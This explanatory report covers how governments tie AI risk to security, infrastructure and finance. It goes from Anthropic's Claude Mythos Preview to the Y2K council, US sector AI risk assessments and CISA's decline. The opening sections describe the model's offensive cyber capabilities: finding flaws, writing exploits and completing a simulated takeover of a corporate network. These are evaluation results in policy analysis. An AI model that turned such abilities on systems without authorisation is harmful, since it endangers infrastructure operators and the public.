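# How governments connect AI risk to security, infrastructure and economic policy

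## Why AI risk crosses the boundaries between government departments

Governments divide the work of protecting a country among many bodies. Intelligence agencies guard secret networks, energy regulators oversee the power grid, central banks and finance ministries oversee banks and payments, and trade officials decide which technology may be exported. Each body has its own laws, budget and staff. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this division poorly because banks, hospitals, power companies and intelligence agencies run much of the same software and increasingly buy AI from the same few firms. One capable model or one bad fault can therefore affect all of them in the same week. Governments have responded with councils, task forces, screening committees and reporting laws that connect departments. Some of these are new, while others date from older dangers, such as the Year 2000 computer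 bug, and now serve as tools or models for dealing with AI.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), and said it would not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before models of similar ability spread. Anthropic warned that failure to do so could severely damage economies, public safety and national security.

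To break in this way, someone has to find a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code, and then write an exploit, which uses the mistake to crash a machine or take it over. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own researchers tested the model's ability to do both. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and left it to read, run and probe the code. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine over the network.

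The larger change was in producing exploits. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this; the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning. Governments may therefore have no weapons project to watch or license, because the ability can arrive in an ordinary commercial product.

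These figures come from the model's developer, but outsiders broadly agree with them. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen cybersecurity tests and called the model a major advance in exploit development. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore claimed only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

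In April the model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This result probably matters more to a power company than the Firefox one.

AI's ability to find and exploit mistakes in code concerned several institutions at once. An intelligence agency could see that it might be used to break into foreign networks as well as its own. Infrastructure operators had old equipment that they could not easily switch off for repairs. Finance ministries had to consider that the same flaw could affect many banks on the same day, and finance authorities began their own response.

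Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the most alarming account of the model. He told a Senate hearing on 11 June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, and the military's Cyber Command. An unnamed official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

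The narrower version is safer to rely on. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, the remark concerned an internal exercise and no outsider had broken in. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of new models, so had reason to put it strongly. Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* spread the quotation, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally.

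Warner made his claim about the country's most secret networks at a public Senate banking committee hearing on innovation and affordability. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists no intelligence officials among the four witnesses, who came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now.

### What the departments are protecting

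Officials use four terms for what is at stake, and they often use them loosely.

*National security* is the protection of a state against attack, spying and coercion, and it can conflict with making software safer. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products (eWeek, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). An agency that finds such a flaw can report it to protect all customers, or keep it for spying abroad and leave them exposed. It was unclear at the time whether any American agency had used Mythos for attack.

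*Critical infrastructure* means systems such as power, water, payments and hospitals whose failure would badly harm a country. Their operators' first priority is to keep them running. A water company may prefer a flaw it knows about to a hurried repair that stops the pumps, while a security agency wants the flaw fixed immediately. In November 2026 a repair disrupted the NSA's own systems. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported three days of trouble on the agency's internal classified network after technicians patched PHP, a widely used programming language. Some of the patched systems had not come back up.

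*Financial stability* is the ability of the financial system to keep lending, paying and trading under stress. Officials who protect it worry less about one bank than about systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the whole system fails. Online banking also suffered outages that November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks, like the NSA, blamed their problems on hasty repairs of flaws that AI had found. Administration officials denied any link between the NSA's trouble and the failures at banks, airlines and Microsoft. Both accounts could be partly right, since separate organisations can each botch a repair without one failure causing another. If the banks were right about the cause, an instruction to patch immediately can take many banks offline together, even if it is sensible for any single bank.

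*Economic security* is secure access to the production, supplies and technology a country depends on. Advanced AI chips are the usual example. At the June hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about such chips ending up in China, and members called for a committee vote on a bill to prevent it, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). A ban on sales keeps the chips away from a rival's army, but it also deprives chip makers of revenue that would help pay for the next generation of chips at home.

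The categories overlap in law as well as in practice. ICBA (2026), the trade body for America's small local banks, noted that the president's June order on AI explicitly counts community banks as part of critical infrastructure. Financial supervisors and infrastructure officials are now both responsible for community banks, and intelligence agencies also become involved if a foreign state breaks into one.

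### Three routes from AI to harm

*Misuse by attackers* is the route that Mythos showed clearly. Few people used to have the skills to find and exploit serious flaws, which protected a great deal of bad code. An attacker with an exploit for a common operating system does not need to pick a sector in advance, because the same code runs in all of them. Restricting access to the model helps for a while, but outsiders got into Mythos through a contractor, according to an automatically generated entry in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Defence also has drawbacks, as the November repairs showed.

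*AI that operators rely on* can fail without being attacked. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They write that an AI failure at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off the power. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in during a failure. Their bank example seems too mild. If many banks bought the same fraud-detection model and it began to block legitimate payments, shops and employers across the country would notice within the day.

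That possibility belongs to the remaining route, *dependence on a few suppliers or on AI investment*. Pendleton and colleagues had already studied the concentration of the world's computing in a handful of cloud companies, and several large cloud outages have since borne out their concern. They see the same pattern in AI, and add that AI increasingly helps to run the power grid while itself depending on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure in AI can therefore disrupt the infrastructure it relies on, and vice versa.

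Supply can also stop for political reasons. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer.

Investment in AI also creates economic dependence. A few AI companies are expected to receive hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment, and their suppliers, lenders and power companies are planning around that spending. If it stopped suddenly, they would all lose income at once, even if every model worked perfectly. Sarah Myers West of AI Now (2026) told the June hearing that the industry poses risks to the American economy whether or not there is an AI bubble. The evidence for this risk is still the thinnest, because it is so far a forecast, whereas cloud outages have already happened.

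### How governments organise, and why it goes wrong

Governments usually manage a risk like this by combining a few basic forms of organisation. A *lead agency* takes responsibility for a risk or a sector while other agencies support it. It knows its own field well but may know little about others. A *coordinating body* is a council, committee or task force whose members come from several agencies. It has a broader view, but it can often only advise, and its members still work for their own ministries.

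A *single regulator* has the legal power to write rules, inspect and punish across a whole field, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for civilian reactors in the United States. Setting one up takes legislation, and someone has to decide what it covers, which is hard when companies under every other regulator use the technology. The lightest arrangement is a *reporting duty*, which requires companies to tell the government about certain events, much as American aircraft operators must report crashes. It produces information, but someone else still has to act on it.

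All of these can fail for mundane reasons, such as confusion over who is responsible or what standard applies. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained in a letter that the administration's oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and its tests of national security risk opaque. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes the letter, which also raised basic questions about Executive Order 14409, the order that set up a voluntary government review of models before release. The senators oppose the administration, but a company preparing a release would need answers to the same questions.

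Secrecy is harder to criticize because there are often good reasons for it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. An intelligence agency has similar reasons to hide the results of a test of its own networks. But a bank supervisor or a water regulator cannot prepare for a danger if the people who know about it are not allowed to describe it.

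Aims can conflict even within a single department. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, but according to the OECD entry, it kept using Mythos while the Pentagon was warning that the model posed a national security risk. Both positions made sense for the people who held them. A coordinating body can do little about such a dispute unless it has the power to settle it.

Budget and staffing cuts can leave an agency with the same legal duties but too few people to carry them out. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps infrastructure operators defend themselves against cyberattacks. It has lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, and the administration has proposed deep cuts to its budget for 2027.

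Four questions bring out most of these weaknesses in any particular arrangement:

- Who takes part?
- What can it find out?
- What can it order?
- What pays for it, and what keeps it alive?

The last question involves law as well as money. A president can cancel a task force that a president created, but a body founded by statute generally lasts until legislators abolish it or stop funding it.

The same questions apply to Project Glasswing, a private scheme. Its launch list included one bank and no power or water company. The partners could use the model to learn a great deal about their own software, and they agreed to share what they could with each other. Nobody in the scheme could order a repair, but Anthropic could put some pressure on the people who maintained the software by reporting a flaw to them and publishing the details after a deadline of at most 135 days. Anthropic paid for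 the first round, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be better placed to run the work. In October it announced that the members would move into an expanded access programme, which Anthropic also runs.

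## The Year 2000 council: repairing software across a whole economy

In the late 1990s the United States had to repair software in nearly every industry before 1 January 2000. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion coordinated the work for about two years, with very little power over the companies that had to do most of it. Several writers have since compared that effort with the rush to repair software flaws that AI finds.

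### The two-digit fault

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1966 became 66. The historian Loeb (2026) gives an example in *New Initials, Old Issues*. To work out the age in 1999 of someone born in 1950, a computer could subtract 50 from 99 and correctly get 49. In 2000, the same program would subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. Some systems would keep running despite the error, some would corrupt their records with wrong numbers, and some would stop working. Someone had to check every system because it was almost impossible to predict what each would do.

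Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved money by leaving the first two digits of the year out of dates. Government and industry standards then made the short date normal, and it remained so after memory became cheap. The programmer Robert Bemer warned about it in print in 1971, but few people paid attention until the 1990s.

By then the fault had spread to systems with a huge number of owners. The Social Security Administration alone had over 50 million lines of code to check. No agency had authority over more than a small part of the private sector, and federal orders were practical only in industries that were already closely regulated, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Finance was closely regulated, but small chemical producers were not. Owners also depended on each other. A bank with perfect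 software still needed electricity and telephone lines, and bad dates could arrive in data from somebody else's computer.

### The council and its working groups

President Bill Clinton created the council on 4 February 1998 with Executive Order 13073, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998). Every executive department had to send a representative with enough authority to commit its resources. The chair held the rank of Assistant to the President and could call on agencies for staff and information. The chair and the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, reported together to the president at least every three months. Agency heads had to give the problem their highest priority. The order gave the chair no power to issue orders to private companies.

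Clinton gave the job to John Koskinen, a former deputy director of OMB. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalled inviting the independent regulators too, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They usually keep their distance from White House initiatives, but all agreed to join. He asked every agency for someone who could make decisions on the spot, since there was no time to check with headquarters.

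At an early meeting the members spent an afternoon listing the parts of the economy where computer failures would hurt the country most. They began with electricity, telecommunications, finance and transport, and ended with 25 areas, including water treatment and drug makers. Each area got a working group that paired a federal agency with the industry's trade associations. The Department of Energy, for example, worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council. Some associations were reluctant at first because they were used to lobbying and writing policy papers and had never organised operations. The groups eventually formed partnerships with over 250 organisations, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

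Koskinen told Government Technology that officials "didn't have the time, even if we had the inclination" to tell people what to do. He relied on embarrassment instead. He invited every state to send its Year 2000 coordinator to a meeting, expecting any governor who had no coordinator to appoint one quickly.

The council learned about progress largely from industry surveys, and starting in January 1999 it pressed the working groups to publish reports every quarter. The oil and gas industry worried that admitting it was only 40% finished would cause panic. Koskinen argued that the public would believe the 40% figure, since an industry willing to lie would say it was done, and that they would then believe a later report that the work was complete.

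Companies graded themselves in these surveys, which was a weakness. But telecommunications companies also assessed the power industry, which they depended on, and banks assessed the telecommunications companies. A House subcommittee gave federal agencies report cards. OMB reported that 21% of the critical systems at 24 major departments and agencies were ready in May 1997, and 99.9% in December 1999.

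Other countries needed to do the same work. About 120 of them sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen later said probably half weren't sure why they were there. In February 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) opened under United Nations auspices with money from the World Bank. It sent national coordinators a bulletin about every ten days, organised regional conferences and collected status reports from 159 countries around the date change, but did no repairs itself. By June 1999, when more than 170 countries attended a second UN meeting, nearly all of them had a serious national programme.

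### Protecting companies that shared what they knew

Almost as soon as Koskinen started, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries told him that their lawyers were advising companies not to share information about the date fault with competitors. Sharing it might break antitrust law, which forbids certain kinds of cooperation between competitors. A company could also be sued if the information it shared was wrong.

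Suppose a large telephone company tested a switch and told a smaller company that the switch worked. If it then failed, the smaller company could sue. If the large company wrongly reported that the switch was faulty, the manufacturer could sue for the damage to its business. Each company was safest saying nothing, but then every company had to repeat the same tests.

Koskinen told Congress that if it could do only one thing about the problem, it should fix this. In October 1998 Congress passed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which gave companies several temporary protections:

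- A company could label a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". In most private lawsuits, opponents could not then use the statement against the company as proof that its contents were true. A company could therefore admit to a fault without handing evidence to the other side.
- Anyone suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that the statement mattered and that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless about the truth. Honest mistakes were mostly safe.
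- Competitors could work together solely to prevent or correct date failures until July 2001. They still could not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts.
- Federal agencies could make specially designated requests for voluntary information. Without the company's consent, they could not pass the answers to anyone else or use them in a civil lawsuit, and the public could not obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act.

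The law gave companies legal protection for their statements about the Year 2000 problem, but they remained responsible for the products they sold. A customer could still sue if a billing system crashed. Regulators kept their powers, and no company had to disclose anything.

The council's final report said the law had led to more disclosures. Several large telecommunications companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and leaders of the power industry began holding regional conferences where local distributors could discuss faults and repairs. The council had wanted the law, so it was not a neutral judge, but its claim is believable because the law directly addressed the lawyers' specific objections. By June 2000 a House subcommittee was holding a hearing on a cybersecurity bill modelled on the law.

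### What it cost and what failed

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 problem. OMB put the federal share at $8.34 billion. Two research firms gave higher totals for the country, between $134 billion and $225 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist put the worldwide bill at $500 billion. There was no agreed way of counting, and some of the money went on new computers and software that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway.

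On 1 January 2000 a ground station failed, and the Defense Department could not process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems. It used backup procedures until the station fully recovered on 3 January. An airport system that warns of dangerous wind shifts failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in severe weather. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.

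The Senate Special Committee knew of hundreds of problems but no serious disruption. It thought the full extent of the problems would probably never be known, because companies had no reason to report faults they could quietly fix. Official reports were incomplete. Thirty-two countries told the international center that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

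Some of the repairs caused new problems. Manatee County in Florida sent out utility bills with the wrong data after changes meant to fix the date problem. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint the government listings in Milwaukee's phone book because its updated software had filled them with errors.

### Whether the money was wasted

Critics pointed out that countries that spent very little had about as few problems at New Year as the big spenders, and concluded that the big spenders could have spent less. The International Y2K Cooperation Center responded with an index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each country had. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the center offered several reasons for the gap.

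One explanation was that some countries depended less on computers, since an office that runs on paper can't have a date fault. Koskinen said the same about developing countries in an interview with the Office of International Information Programs. But the index already adjusted for the number of systems, and Sweden's figure was still about 160 times Bulgaria's. Having fewer computers can't explain the whole gap, although the systems in richer countries were probably also more complex and more connected.

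Countries that started their Year 2000 repairs later could do the same work for much less money. In 1996, repairing a line of code on a large business computer cost $1 to $2. Automated tools later cut that to a few cents.

Countries that started late could also skip much of the search for faulty chips by using what others had found. Early on, nobody knew which power plants, lifts or telephone systems contained chips that would fail because of the date. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3% of the chips in such systems to fail, but by the end of 1999 testing had put the rate at 0.001%. It also helped latecomers that multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites and that some organisations set their computers' clocks back, though this only postponed the problem.

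The chip figures also support the critics' case. If the true failure rate was at least two thousand times lower than the forecast, much of the early spending on chips went to checks that found very few faults. But nobody could have known the rate was that low without first paying for checks.

The evidence shows that the fault was real and that repairs mattered. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software charged some customers twice. Most of the misdated Medicare claims came from providers that had not upgraded their systems. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. Banks and payroll departments would have had similar failures on a much larger scale if they had done nothing.

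It is hard to judge whether $100 billion was the right amount, because every heavily computerised country made repairs, which leaves nothing to compare the United States with. Most of the favourable verdicts also come from people who ran or oversaw the work. The Senate committee argued that, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, a smaller effort would have been too risky. That seems right even if some of the spending turned out to be unnecessary.

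### Comparison with AI

The council had a deadline that nobody could postpone, which made it easier to get attention and borrow staff, and also meant that the work would end. The council closed at the end of March 2000, after watching for trouble on 29 February, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). As planned from the start, OMB also closed the council's $47 million Information Coordination Center, which had tracked failures during the date change, and gave most of its equipment to the federal disaster agency. Some lawmakers wanted to keep the center to deal with cyberattacks, and its former director, Peter Kind, called the closure a missed "golden opportunity" in Route Fifty's *Y2K center director calls its closing lost opportunity* (2000).

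Unlike the Year 2000 bug, software flaws found by AI have no fixed date by which they must be repaired. Dash wrote in *Y2K 2.0* (2026) that organisations again have to update everything at once, but this time without knowing which systems are faulty or when the deadline is. Blessing, who once prepared the BBC's systems in the Americas for the date change, wrote in *Every Day is Y2K* that "There will be no midnight." Koskinen made a similar point long before Mythos, saying "Cybersecurity will be with us forever" in *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity* (Lee, 2010).

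The date fault was also a single, known mistake, so programmers could build tools to search for it and test their repairs months ahead. The flaws that AI finds are all different, and new ones keep appearing. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws that Mythos found. Making repairs this quickly leaves less time for testing, which may have contributed to the November outages.

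Nobody was trying to exploit the date fault, so an industry could safely announce that it was only 40% ready. Security flaws have to stay secret until someone repairs them, which makes the council's public openness hard to copy. Its protections for companies that share information privately would still be useful. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, faces the same problem of getting companies to share information.

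A chair with the president's backing is the one advantage a government can still choose to provide. Dash doubted in April 2026 that the American government would respond competently, and expected companies, universities and local governments to coordinate among themselves. The Year 2000 working groups relied on such voluntary cooperation, but they also had someone in the White House who could bring the agencies and industries together.

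## American infrastructure sectors and their AI risk assessments

The Year 2000 council closed when its work was done, but the United States now has a similar, permanent arrangement that pairs federal agencies with the industries that run its infrastructure. In January 2024 those agencies delivered their first assessments of the risks AI poses to each industry. None of the assessments measured both how likely the risks were and how much harm they would cause.

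### Sixteen sectors and nine agencies

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services, health care, communications, dams and food. Every sector has at least one *sector risk management agency*, a federal agency assigned to work with it on its risks. Nine departments and agencies share this job, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Treasury works with banks, the Department of Energy with power and fuel companies, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with water companies. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is responsible for eight sectors itself and coordinates the work across all 16.

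Companies and local governments own most of the infrastructure, so the industries also have their own organizations. A *sector coordinating council* brings together owners, operators and trade associations to discuss plans with their agency. An *information-sharing centre*, such as WaterISAC for the water sector, collects reports of attacks from its members and sends out warnings.

Suppose a town's water company discovers that a stranger has been changing the settings on a pump. The company can tell WaterISAC, which warns other water companies, while the EPA advises on keeping the supply safe. If power stations use the same controller, CISA, as national coordinator, has to notice and alert the Department of Energy. Much of this depends on voluntary cooperation, and even the federal part is unfinished. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 2026 letter to DHS, criticized CISA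 for still not having issued guidance to the sector agencies on working with other agencies to protect operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps, turbines and other machinery.

### Binding rules in some sectors, advice in others

A 2021 law requires each sector risk management agency to provide expertise, assess risks and support its sector. The agency can order a repair only if another law gives it that power, so it is not necessarily a regulator.

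Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules. CISA is the agency responsible for the sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to protect their digital systems and can punish those who don't. The electricity grid has binding reliability rules, and bank supervisors can order banks to fix their computer systems. Pipelines got compulsory cybersecurity rules only after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and the company shut down a major fuel supply to the East Coast.

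The EPA tried something similar for water in 2023, when it told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states and two water associations challenged the requirement, a court suspended it, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Officials have since offered help instead. *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* (Starks, 2026) describes a six-month trial in which technology companies help protect water systems from foreign attackers. The White House's cyber office and the Texas Cyber Command oversee the trial.

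Agencies can also lose binding powers. CISA inspected high-risk chemical plants for security until July 2023, when Congress failed to renew the programme.

An AI control system sold to both a nuclear plant and a small water company would face strict cybersecurity rules at the plant and little more than advice at the water company. The water company probably also has fewer people who could spot a problem.

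### The AI risk assessments of 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, gave the sector agencies 90 days to assess how AI could endanger their sectors and required them to repeat the assessment every year. CISA sent them a template and a list of three dangers: attacks that use AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and faults in the design or installation of AI. The list had no separate entry for dependence on a few suppliers.

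The agencies delivered 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector. GAO then spent most of 2024 reviewing them. It took six basic requirements from existing federal guidance, checked the requirements with experts and compared each assessment against them. An assessment fully met a requirement only if it covered every part of it. GAO also interviewed officials and sent questions to the industry councils.

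| Requirement | Fully met it | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 partly met it |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly met it, 1 did not |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 did not |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly met it, 10 did not |

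The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and proposed sensible precautions, such as backup systems and switches for shutting down a compromised AI. But only one assessment covered the likelihood of a risk, and none combined likelihood with the scale of the harm.

It is hard to decide which risk to fix first without estimating both likelihood and harm. Suppose a utility has one AI problem with a 50% chance of happening in any year, which would cost $1 million, and another with a 1% chance, which would cost $500 million. Which one looks worse depends on whether the utility considers only likelihood or only harm. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of $500,000 a year for the first problem and $5 million for the second, so the rarer problem deserves more attention unless it is much harder to fix. CISA faces the same choice on a larger scale when it decides which sectors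 to help.

GAO also thought the missing estimates helped explain the poor results on the last requirement. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable without specifying them. Another listed precautions against attackers who use AI but did not connect the precautions to particular attacks.

The agencies had reasonable excuses for not estimating likelihood. They had only 90 days, and most of them followed a DHS template that did not include likelihood. CISA officials added that AI was too new in these industries to provide much historical data. A precise probability would have been a guess, but an agency can rank dangers as high, medium or low without much data, and other experts can then dispute the written ranking.

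GAO did not name the sectors that did best because it considered the details too sensitive. The assessments are also badly out of date, since agencies wrote them more than two years before Anthropic announced Mythos, which made skilled attacks much cheaper. Most agencies did not estimate the likelihood of such attacks in 2024, so they have no earlier figure to revise and would have to start from nothing.

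### What became of the recommendation

GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly improve its guidance and template and share them with all the sector agencies. DHS agreed and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. CISA had already issued a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to match precautions to specific uses of AI and to consider risks that cross sectors. The template still did not fully cover the likelihood of risks.

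President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. The sector agencies kept their general duty under the 2021 law to assess risks, but no longer had a yearly deadline for assessing AI risks.

Two months later Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy. DHS paused work on National Security Memorandum 22, which had named CISA as national coordinator in 2024, and told GAO that it did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation, which amounts to improving a form and its instructions, as open. The new completion date was 31 March 2027, exactly two years after the original one.

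### The framework and the AI safety board

In November 2024 DHS also published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which Government Technology described as a playbook for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Under the voluntary framework, cloud companies were to vet their suppliers and guard their data centres, developers were to test models for dangerous abilities, and operators were to protect customers' data and be open about how they used AI. CISA officials told GAO that the framework covered the impact of a failure but not its likelihood. This was also the main gap in the sector assessments.

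The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) developed the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. ClearanceJobs reported in 2024 that the board had 22 members from a range of sectors and would advise on preventing and preparing for AI disruptions to critical services. Members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company, so people who built the models served alongside people who ran infrastructure. The board could only advise, and it lasted about nine months, until the new administration ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees in January 2025.

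The framework had no legal force, so once the board was gone, a company that had promised to follow it could stop doing so.

### The forum for talking to industry

In March 2025 DHS also closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where government and industry had discussed threats for almost two decades. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their records, but a power company cannot safely describe an unrepaired weakness in public. DHS set up CIPAC in 2006, and the secretary exempted it from that law (CISA, 2023), which let companies discuss such weaknesses in private.

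CIPAC let the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies talk privately with the owners of power, water and telecommunications systems. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that many operators felt blindsided by CIPAC's closure and lost access to threat intelligence they had relied on. CyberScoop also reported that Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned electricity companies, told Congress in early 2026 that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open discussion.

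Some operators began to organise. In May, Geller (2026) reported on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*. The alliance's main goal was to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis.

On 1 July 2026 DHS established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and appoints its members. It has councils for single sectors, industries, regions and threats that cross sectors. A council of the last type would be well suited to discussing an AI model that finds flaws in software used by hospitals, banks and power companies.

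ANCHOR-CI meetings are also exempt from the open-meetings law. The 2023 notice shows that CIPAC had the same exemption, although CyberScoop called it a key difference between the two. The new councils still only advise. Because they depend on a decision by the homeland security secretary, a later secretary could close them as abruptly as Kristi Noem closed CIPAC.

### The information-sharing law

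Companies also need legal protection when they warn each other outside government meetings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides it for cyberattacks, much as the 1998 disclosure law did for the Year 2000 fault. A company that follows the act's rules can share technical signs of an attack with competitors and the government without facing lawsuits or antitrust charges for doing so. The government also can't release the information in response to public records requests.

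Congress let the 2015 cyber information-sharing law expire at the end of September 2025. Lawmakers have since revived it for short periods, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that experts consulted for a November GAO report wanted a long-term renewal.

*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's protections through 2035. They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing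 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul has long accused the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, of helping to censor Americans online, an issue largely separate from whether companies should warn each other about attacks.

Companies can still share information during a lapse, but their lawyers have reason to object, as they did in 1998. Even when the law is in force, it covers attacks and security weaknesses, which makes it a poor fit for some AI failures. If a bank's AI began blocking legitimate payments without an attacker's involvement, the law would probably not protect a warning to other banks.

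### CISA with fewer people

CISA now has to run the new councils, coordinate 16 sectors and look after eight of them with about two-thirds of the staff it had in January 2025. It has also scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Nick Andersen has been running the agency as acting director, and Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, as director.

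Andersen has chosen to rebuild with generalists. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This makes sense for a small agency that can't afford a specialist for every industry, and it might suit AI flaws that affect many sectors at once. But a generalist may not know which repairs would stop a water company's pumps.

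CISA's strategic plan, published in October 2026, mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). It does give special attention to companies' dependence on outside suppliers, which overlaps with AI risk.

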